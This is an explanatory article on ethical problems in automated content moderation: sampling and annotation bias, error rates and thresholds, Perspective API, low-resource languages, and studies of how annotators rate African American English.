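# Ethical issues in automated content moderation: biased data, bias amplification, privacy, safety and human control

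## How automated moderation works and where the ethical problems arise

Automated content moderation uses software to find abusive posts and then remove them, hide them or pass them to a person. Abusive language here means language that could offend, demean or marginalise someone, from insults and threats to hate speech. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, more than 40% of US adults said they had experienced harassment online, and 18% had experienced severe forms such as physical threats. Platforms automate moderation because they receive far more posts than people could read, and because reading abuse all day harms moderators. Moderators report high rates of burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress, according to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), a survey of research on abuse detection from the standpoint of ethics and human rights.

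### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a woman posts, "A man on the bus told me to go back where I came from." Most readers would see at once that she is reporting abuse. Whether a moderation system treats her post as harmless depends on decisions people made long before she wrote it.

The platform has to write rules, some of which reflect the law. But the European Commission reports that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the European Union in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions. Companies therefore mostly decide where rudeness becomes abuse. Researchers do not agree on where to draw that line either. Some messages that count as hate speech in one widely used dataset would not qualify under other research teams' definitions.

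Developers then collect training data, the past posts from which the software learns patterns. Abuse makes up a small share of posts, so a random sample would contain little of it. Most teams therefore search for words and phrases they already associate with abuse. A search for "go back where you came from" would return many posts by attackers and few by their targets. This is sampling bias, a systematic difference between the posts in the dataset and those the system will moderate. Annotators then label each post, often by majority vote. If they tend to mark any post that repeats a racist phrase as abusive, the labels have annotation bias, a systematic skew that comes from the annotators, their instructions or the way their votes are combined.

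Developers use the labelled posts to train a classifier, a model that assigns a post to a category such as abusive or not abusive. The classifier usually gives each post a score, and the system acts on posts that score above a threshold chosen by the platform. If the woman's post scores 0.74 and the threshold is 0.70, the system might delete the post, hide it, or hold it for a moderator. Some researchers have proposed a milder action called quarantine, in which the recipient gets a warning and decides whether to view the post.

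Kiritchenko and colleagues describe two ways to involve people in automated moderation. Moderators can check doubtful posts before publication, which protects readers from harmful content but slows the conversation. Or the software can decide alone, and a person reviews the decision only if the user objects. In the second case, the user has to notice that the post is gone, work out why, and appeal. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that governs how platforms moderate content, explain decisions and handle complaints, gives users the right to appeal. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or some 50 million. People who appeal are not a random sample, so 30% is not the error rate of moderation as a whole.

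### Counting the mistakes

The table below uses invented numbers: 10,000 posts, of which 200 are abusive.

| | System flags the post | System leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless posts | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The woman's post is one of the 100 false positives, harmless posts that the system treats as abusive. The 50 abusive posts that it treats as harmless are false negatives. Three ratios follow from these counts:

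- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system wrongly flags: 100 out of 9,800, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive: 150 out of 250, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of abusive posts that the system flags: 150 out of 200, or 75%.

Harmless posts outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1 here, so even a false positive rate of 1% means that many people are wrongly flagged, and two in five flagged posts are harmless. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reveal this problem. It is 98.5% here, but a system that never flagged anything would score 98%.

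Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the platform raises it to 0.90 and the system flags 100 abusive posts and 20 harmless ones. Precision rises to 83%, recall falls to 50%, and the woman's post stays up, along with 50 more abusive posts than before.

According to the European Commission, the DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected what eight large platforms declared for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a precision of 0.96, but a recall of only 0.52, which would mean that its systems missed nearly half of the violating content. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content but a recall of 0.0015, or about one or two violations found in every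 thousand. TikTok reported a recall of 0.94. Differences this large may well come from how each company counted rather than from the quality of its filters. The platforms calculated these numbers themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found that several had ignored the Commission's instructions on how to break them down.

### Three kinds of system

The traditional design is a classifier trained on labelled posts. The most influential example is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. A newspaper or forum sent it a comment and got back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment was toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day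 at its peak and that the *New York Times* was among the publishers that used it. It also became a standard research tool. Of 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 83 evaluated Perspective itself, and the other 140 used it to measure toxicity in online debate, filter training text or grade the output of language models.

Jigsaw described the score as roughly the percentage of people who would find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, and the scores did not correspond to severity or to agreement among annotators. Users also had to choose their own threshold, and many studies never reported theirs. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When another team rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version,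 the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with migration. Much of the evidence about bias in moderation comes from tests of this one service, which nobody will be able to rerun after it closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that some checking remains possible.

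A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a language model built to judge whether text is harmful. The operator defines harm in a policy prompt, a set of written moderation rules given to the model as instructions, so a platform can change a rule without relabelling thousands of posts. The drawback, according to Hartmann and colleagues, is that whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as harm, and operators track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

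A platform can also give a policy prompt to a general language model that was not built for moderation. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, argue that such models can handle sarcasm, cultural reference and coded language that older classifiers miss, and can explain their decisions. They are also slow and expensive, so large platforms use small, fast models for most posts and large ones for unclear cases. The woman's post would be a good candidate for a large model, but would reach one only if the small model's score marked it as unclear. Developers also use language models to write and label training examples, summarise cases for human reviewers and audit past decisions, so a skew in one model can enter the same system at several points.

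It is hard to tell how far platforms rely on automated moderation in 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today, which cited the company's latest DSA report. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put AI's share of its content review at 50% in June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). But the companies' filings do not always agree with one another. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements of reasons, the records the DSA requires for individual moderation decisions, from the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it had made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, but described extensive automation in their periodic reports.

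### Eight principles and a shorter list

Kiritchenko and colleagues sorted the ethical problems using eight themes on which documents about AI principles converge. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center identified the themes in 2020 by comparing 36 prominent documents written by governments, companies, professional bodies and advocacy groups from several regions of the world. Kiritchenko and colleagues then asked what each theme requires of abuse detection.

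The same three researchers gave a shorter list in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022), a technical paper on updating classifiers for new kinds of abuse. They listed sampling and annotation biases, bias amplification, user privacy, safety and security, and human control, "among others". The table compares the two lists.

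| Principle | What it demands of abuse detection | Counterpart in the shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of human values | Balancing free speech against equality and dignity | None |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Equal performance on posts by and about different groups | Sampling bias, annotation bias, bias amplification |
| Transparency and explainability | Models that developers can inspect; reasons that users can understand | None |
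| Privacy | Protection of personal data and of users' control over it | User privacy |
| Safety and security | Attention to the cost of both kinds of error; resistance to deception | Safety and security |
| Accountability | Audits, a way to appeal, clear legal responsibility | None |
| Human control of technology | Human review of contested automated decisions | Human control |
| Professional responsibility | Accurate systems, consultation with those affected, refusal of harmful projects | None |

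Three of the problems on the shorter list concern fairness. The survey had already covered two of them, as selection bias and label bias. The third, bias amplification, occurs when a model links a group to a label more strongly than its training data does. The survey had no separate heading for it, and the closest match is what the survey calls bias in system output. The four principles without a counterpart are mostly duties of companies and researchers. The problems on the shorter list are easier to trace to a step in the pipeline. Sampling bias enters when developers collect posts, annotation bias when people label them, and amplification during training. The eight themes also overlap a good deal, as expected, since they weren't designed for moderation. For instance, the right to appeal belongs to both accountability and human control.

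### Free expression and equal dignity

Promotion of human values is the broadest of the eight, and it includes the conflict between free speech and other rights that makes moderation contentious. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects freedom of speech, but most legal systems that protect it also limit it where it conflicts with other rights, as in defamation or hate speech. The case for limits is based on the harm speech can do. Abuse can cause serious psychological damage and lead to physical violence. People who repeatedly hear that they are inferior may come to believe it, and dehumanising language makes others less willing to help its targets.

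Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that free speech and dignity are less opposed than they look. Threats and insults drive people out of public discussion, so protecting the dignity of minorities also protects their freedom to speak. This is a persuasive answer to the view that any removal is a loss for free speech, but it leaves open where the threshold for removal should be and who should set it. They themselves cite the worry that companies' largely unchecked power over speech may endanger it more than government intervention would.

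Each kind of error harms one side of this conflict. A false positive removes someone's legitimate speech and can damage their reputation or livelihood. Black activists have reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism, much like the post about the bus, and in 2020 small businesses lost revenue when Facebook's software removed their innocuous advertisements. A false negative leaves the target exposed to abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic failed to flag a tweet that called the "chinavirus" a biological attack by China. Some abuse is never checked at all. In 2019, *Time* reported that Facebook's hate speech detection worked in only about 40 languages.

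The same people are often harmed by both false positives and false negatives, so a platform can't choose a threshold just by weighing one group's interests against another's. Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans, as well as posts by and about LGBTQ people. Hartmann and colleagues report that it also missed hate directed at marginalised groups. No threshold is good for people in this position, because a lower one deletes more of their own posts and a higher one leaves up more of the hate directed at them.

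## Collecting posts: how sampling creates bias

Random sampling would avoid much of the bias that enters during collection, but few teams use it because abuse is so rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, a team that wants 5,000 abusive examples would have to label about half a million posts. Annotators for *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labeled 20,000 random tweets from Kenya and found 31 hateful ones.

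Most teams look for abusive posts instead. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive, and that four of the datasets contained only abusive content.

### Where teams look for abuse

The most direct method is to search for hateful words. The dataset behind *Hate Lingo* (2018), a linguistic analysis of hate speech on Twitter, consists of tweets that contain an expression from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms, and that also mention another account and include some form of "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample to be hate speech, so they spent little time labelling tweets that weren't. But the search could only find tweets with explicit hate terms. It would have missed both the woman's post about the bus and the remark she was reporting, since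 neither contains a slur.

Researchers call abuse explicit if it uses abusive words, and implicit if it works by other means, such as sarcasm, jokes or stereotypes. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman". To find posts like that, a team can search for subjects that attract abuse rather than for abusive words. This finds implicit abuse, but only about the subjects the team thought of.

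Other teams select posts by who wrote them. One widely used dataset of Wikipedia comments combines a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. Such a dataset over-represents the habits of people who were caught and under-represents those who are only occasionally abusive. Snowball sampling, which one team used on Instagram, starts with a few accounts or posts and follows their connections, so it tends to stay within one social circle. Vidgen and Derczynski also note that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones. A classifier trained on such data may partly learn to recognise a political style.

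Reports from users and moderators are another source of posts. Two large datasets of this kind come from news sites in Slovenia and Croatia. They include spam and sexual content as well as abuse, because moderators remove all three. They also leave out whatever nobody reported or removed, which can be a large share of the abuse. A 2017 study found that 82% of personal attacks on Wikipedia editors went unaddressed.

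Finally, people can write synthetic examples. One team asked experts in countering hate speech to write hateful posts, and another had schoolchildren act out a cyberbullying scenario. Writers can deliberately cover rare and implicit kinds of abuse, and researchers don't have to copy strangers' posts without consent. But the examples reflect what the writers think abuse looks like. Examples written by language models presumably have the same weakness.

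### Football, Hollywood and a handful of authors

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets. For three, the creators took a random sample of posts and added others that were likely to be abusive. For the other three, they selected posts by topic or search term from the start. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on each dataset, then tested it on held-out posts from that dataset and on the other five.

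They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They calculated it separately for abusive and harmless posts and averaged the two, so a classifier that gave every post the same label would score below 50%. The last column of the table shows the average of their five cross-dataset scores.

| Dataset and source | Sampling | Share abusive | Abuse with an explicit term | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
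|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Random, then boosted | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2% | 69.7% |
| Founta (Twitter) | Random, then boosted | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| Razavi (mixed) | Random, then boosted | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Warner (mixed) | Chosen topics or terms | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8% | 54.9% |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Chosen topics or terms | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5% | 58.4% |
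| Kumar (Facebook) | Chosen topics or terms | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

Every classifier did worse on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. The datasets differ in platform as well as in sampling, but platform can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers trained on Kaggle's Wikipedia comments still scored 86% on Founta's tweets, and those trained on the tweets scored 85% on the comments.

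The classifier scored 80.5% on the Waseem dataset, even though less than half of the abuse in it contains an explicit term, which should make it harder to detect. The score was high because the dataset's creators, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, had collected many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and a large number of these were sexist. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were therefore among the four words most strongly associated with abuse. In the Founta dataset, the top words were nearly all profanities or slurs.

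Topic bias occurs when a classifier learns to recognise a subject instead of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues ran a classifier trained on the Waseem dataset on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. When they removed 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%.

This sort of mistake does less harm to football fans than to other groups. In the Warner dataset, "Hollywood" was one of the words most predictive of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the media, and almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. In the Kumar dataset, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. A classifier trained on these posts may learn to treat mentions of being Jewish or common Arabic names as signs of abuse.

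Sampling can also create author bias. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem dataset, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can therefore do well on this dataset by recognising the writing styles of those three accounts.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, showed how far this dataset had inflated published results. The developers of two systems had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on it, partly because of mistakes in testing. One team had used all the tweets, including those reserved for testing, to learn how to represent words. The other had duplicated the hateful tweets before dividing the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Correcting these mistakes lowered the scores to 73% and 80%. On a different collection of tweets, both systems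 scored about 47%. When Arango and colleagues divided the original data so that no author appeared in both sets, the scores were 44% and 35%.

Arango and colleagues then allowed each author at most 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets by other people from another dataset. The new training set was half the size of the old one, yet F1 for hateful tweets in the outside collection rose from about 21% to 53% for one system and 62% for the other. They credit the wider spread of authors, but their tables also show that the false positive rate rose from 4% to 58% for the first system and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the second. The share of hateful tweets in the training data also rose, from 32% to 42%, which by itself could make a classifier more likely to flag tweets. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the wider spread of authors.

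### Class ratio, platform talk and implicit abuse

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) tested the effect of the ratio of harmless to toxic comments separately. They kept all the toxic comments in the Wikipedia dataset, varied the number of harmless ones, and tested each resulting classifier on tweets. With more harmless comments in training, the classifier missed more abuse and wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets. F1 barely changed, from 89.6% with equal numbers to 89.9% with about ten harmless comments for every toxic one, so F1 alone would not have revealed the shift. Tripling the size of the dataset at a fixed ratio made no difference.

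Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also sorted the 160,000 comments into 20 topics using a topic model, software that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven topics concerned the running of Wikipedia, such as editing, citations and deleted articles. These eleven topics made up 54% of the dataset but only 18% of the toxic comments. A classifier trained only on them wrongly flagged many ordinary tweets, which are very different from discussions of citations.

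Removing the eleven topics from the full dataset left the classifier's performance on Wikipedia comments unchanged. On tweets, it correctly classified 97% of harmless posts, up from 96%, and 65% of hateful posts, up from 62%. The share of racist tweets it caught fell from 35% to 32%. The gains are small, but a topic model needs no labels, so the dataset's creators could have dropped more than half of the comments before paying people to label them.

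Neither adjustment helps much with detecting implicit abuse. The full Wikipedia classifier caught 94% of tweets in a general "abusive" category, but only 26% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem dataset. Nejadgholi and colleagues found the same weakness with anti-Asian abuse during the pandemic. Classifiers trained on general data scored an F1 of 65% to 69% on a collection in which 85% of the abuse was explicit, but only 27% to 29% on one in which 8% was explicit. In *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) blame the design of existing datasets and propose dividing implicit abuse into subtypes that researchers can tackle separately. That seems sensible, since dehumanising comparisons and sarcastic compliments share few features that a classifier could learn.

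### What happens when abuse is rare again

Even a classifier that has learned the right patterns will look better on a boosted test set than in use. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% is given 10,000 posts.

| | Test set, 30% abusive | Live traffic, 1% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 3,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (90%) | 2,700 | 90 |
| Harmless posts | 7,000 | 9,900 |
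| Wrongly flagged (5%) | 350 | 495 |
| Precision | 2,700 ÷ 3,050 = 88.5% | 90 ÷ 585 = 15.4% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On live traffic there are far more harmless posts for it to get wrong, so more than five in six of the posts it flags are harmless. In general:

precision = (recall × share abusive) ÷ (recall × share abusive + false positive rate × share harmless)

To restore 88.5% precision on live traffic with the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.12%, or one harmless post in 850. The calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same outside the test set, but the cross-dataset results suggest that they often don't.

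Tonneau and colleagues measured the drop on real posts. They drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries from the full set of about 375 million posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Three annotators labelled each sampled tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

The team then tested public hate speech models, including Perspective API, using average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all possible thresholds. The models averaged 87.2% on functional tests, which are short examples written to check particular abilities, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

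The arithmetic above explains some of that fall. A model that scored tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets, so any model's result tends to drop when hate becomes rarer. But the models also gave high hate scores to tweets that weren't hateful. On average, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model rated most hateful in each sample were merely offensive, with insults or swearing but no attack on a group. Others quoted hate speech to report it, as the woman on the bus did.

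Tonneau and colleagues also found that academic datasets cover the wrong targets of hate. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in German tweets, but researchers have seldom collected it. Across the twelve samples, models did better where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. But twelve samples are few, and the share of hateful tweets, which affects the score, varied between them. India had both the highest share and the best result. The finding is a reason to check which targets a dataset covers, but it is weak evidence that the dataset's size doesn't matter.

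To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with these models, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. Reading 1% would have caught 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most samples. These figures are for public models available in August 2024, and the two general language models among them were small. Newer systems may well do better, as may platforms' private systems, which can also use a user's history and the rest of the conversation. However, the rarity of hateful posts will still lower the precision of all these systems.

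### Languages with little data

Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets available in early 2020 and found a narrow range of sources and languages. Of these, 39 used Twitter, largely because its data was easy to download. English appeared in 25, Arabic in six, and Russian and Farsi in none.

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) filled part of the gap with tweets in 15 African languages, including Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yorùbá. Twitter's data service recognised only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team built its own language identifier for social media posts. The team gathered search terms from native speakers and existing lists, and social media influencers asked their followers to submit hateful words through an anonymous form.

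Keywords were still an unreliable sign of abuse. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot sample were harmless. For Hausa and several other languages, the team therefore asked annotators to pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labelling began. For Twi and Kinyarwanda, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from public figures known for abusive posts.

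This solved the shortage of abuse but left too few neutral tweets in the Twi data, only 180 of 3,901. A model trained on the Twi data alone reached an F1 of 91% on abusive tweets but 22% on neutral ones, so it had learned very little about what harmless Twi looks like. The Yorùbá data had just 150 hateful tweets, and the trained model scored 7% on hate, while GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, scored 53% after seeing 20 examples. General models may therefore help most where labelled data is scarcest, although their performance across languages needs separate testing.

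Academics and donors, rather than platforms, carried out and funded this work. The Lacuna Fund, founded by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and a Canadian development agency, supported *AfriHate*. The British government, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation supported *HateDay*. Platforms hold far more posts but rarely share the ones they have moderated, and Twitter has since ended the free academic access that Muhammad and colleagues relied on. Commercial crowdsourcing sites had no suitable annotators for these languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers itself. The team warns against using models built on its data to remove posts automatically, because the risk of false positives is too high, and wants native or near-native speakers to check the decisions.

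### Checks for anyone building a dataset

Most of these problems are cheap to detect, and some show up before anyone has labelled a post.

- Run a topic model on the raw posts. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko suggest thinning out topics that dominate only because of the platform or a passing news story, and keeping those about groups that often face abuse.
- After labelling, list the words most strongly associated with abuse. If "football" or a common name is near the top, collect more ordinary posts that contain it.
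- Look for topics that combine a dialect with abusive labels. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English. Most topics had no link with the dialect, but annotators had disproportionately labelled certain topics associated with it as abusive.
- Limit the number of posts per author, and keep each author's posts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Divide the data before duplicating anything.
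- Test on a dataset that another team collected. Report errors on harmless and abusive posts separately, and do the same for explicit and implicit abuse.
- Label a random sample of live posts to estimate how common abuse is, then report precision at that rate.

The results belong in a data statement, a standard description of where language data came from, who wrote it and who labelled it. Datasheets are similar documents for any machine-learning data, and also cover intended uses and maintenance. Vidgen and Derczynski found that only four of the 63 datasets fully described the people who wrote the posts, and all four were synthetic. Privacy is an obstacle. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of one research competition which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined, partly because of European data protection law. But a builder can still publish the share of posts from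 the most prolific accounts without identifying anyone.

The documentation should also record when the tweets were downloaded. Several popular datasets contain only labels and tweet IDs, so each new user has to download the text. One such dataset lost more than 60% of its content within about a year. Abusive tweets tend to disappear faster than harmless ones, and openly abusive tweets probably disappear first, so two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may train on quite different data.

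## Labelling posts: how annotators introduce bias

Labelling can bias a dataset even when the posts were collected without mistakes. The bias may come from who the annotators are, the instructions they get, or how little they can see of the speaker and the conversation. A finished dataset rarely shows which of these causes is responsible, because it contains a label for each post and almost nothing about how the annotator chose it. Researchers have had to run experiments instead. Most of the work on race concerns African American English.

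### African American English and toxicity labels

Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English (AAE) understand the second sentence as equally harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which includes this example, traces such errors to the labels in training data.

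Sap and colleagues examined two widely used datasets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The smaller has 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the larger has 99,996 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The team estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE), using a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to US census data on race. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). Almost all the correlations held when the team removed every tweet containing a given word, testing one word at a time. The exception was the weaker correlation with "hateful" in the larger dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

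Sampling could have produced part of these correlations before anyone labelled a tweet, so they do not prove that the annotators were wrong. The search for the smaller dataset began with terms from Hatebase, and many of its AAE tweets may be there only because they contained a listed word.

The team then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets from the same source. The table shows how often each classifier applied a label that the annotators had not.

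| Wrongly applied label | Tweets in AAE | Tweets in White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller dataset) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (larger dataset) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These errors are measured against the annotators' own labels, so they add to any bias in those labels. They would not have been visible from accuracy alone, since the first classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly and only 87.5% of the others. This was possible only because at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test data were labelled "offensive".

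The pattern also held on other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for White-aligned English. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes recognising dialect from text as tricky and contested, so a second check, based on self-reported race, is more convincing. It used 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people, most of them Black or White, and the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. These gaps count as bias only if the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, as Sap and colleagues assume. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found gaps in the same direction with five Twitter datasets.

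### What annotators can see of the speaker

The strongest evidence about the annotators themselves comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues, who showed the same tweets to three separate groups of workers but varied what each group knew about the author. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, covering different dialects and labels, and recruited the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw the dialect that software had inferred, which the team calls dialect priming, and the remaining 81 saw the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

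The results for AAE tweets are below. The mean in the last column counts "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| What workers saw | "Yes", offensive to me | "Yes", could offend anyone | Mean, could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% | 0.44 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about the author's likely race significantly changed the ratings of whether a tweet offended the workers themselves, lowering the mean from 0.33 to 0.25.

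The size of the effect is more certain than its cause. Workers in both primed groups received information about the author, but they also read a note that certain words "are usually less toxic when used by a minority", with examples of words that are harmless in AAE. The experiment can't show which of the two changed their answers. About three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that many "offensive" labels depend on what the annotator knows, but without correct answers from AAE speakers for each tweet, it can't show how many of the original labels were mistakes.

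It also left out the surrounding conversation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but which is often banter among African Americans. Annotators could usually tell which was meant from the messages before it. The woman's post about the bus needs less context because it opens by mentioning the man who insulted her. If she had just repeated his words in reply to a friend's question, an annotator who saw only her reply could not have known that she was the target.

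### What annotators are told

In the same experiment, the wording of the question also affected the answers. In the control group, the same workers judging the same AAE tweets answered "yes" 26.9% of the time when asked whether a tweet was offensive to them, and 42.5% of the time when asked whether it was offensive to anyone. This gap of 15.6 percentage points is larger than the effect of either kind of priming. If the only instruction is "Is this offensive?", each annotator has to choose which of the two questions to answer, and the resulting labels will mix both.

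Many teams try to prevent this by giving annotators a detailed definition of abuse. A definition may well make labels more consistent, but it does not remove dialect bias, because it does not explain what a phrase means in a dialect the annotator doesn't speak. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) notes that the annotators of both Twitter datasets in the 2019 study had detailed definitions, and the link with AAE still appeared.

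Instructions also determine which distinctions annotators can record. In a large set of Wikipedia comments, workers could mark a comment as quoting or reporting a personal attack made elsewhere, which is close to what the woman on the bus was doing. The dataset also has a general label for any form of personal attack, and *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) used only that label, to compare groups of annotators. A platform that trained its filter on only the general label would discard the information it needed to treat victims and attackers differently.

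### Who the annotators are

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues studied how perceptions of toxicity vary with identity and belief. They therefore asked US participants how offensive and how racist they found each post, and deliberately gave them no definition to apply.

In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English (AAE), and five that contained swearwords but did not insult any group. The participants were 85% White and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. After rating the posts, they completed questionnaires on seven attitudes. One questionnaire, the Modern Racism Scale, measures resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. The others covered support for unrestricted offensive speech, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism, belief in a single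 correct English, empathy and altruism.

The table shows the correlations that Sap and colleagues found. A dash means that they reported no significant link.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Posts with swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
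| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significance) | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in a single correct English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

The first column is strong evidence that beliefs affect labels. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. For AAE posts, the same calculation gives less than 1%. The paper's main finding, that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, is therefore based on a very small association.

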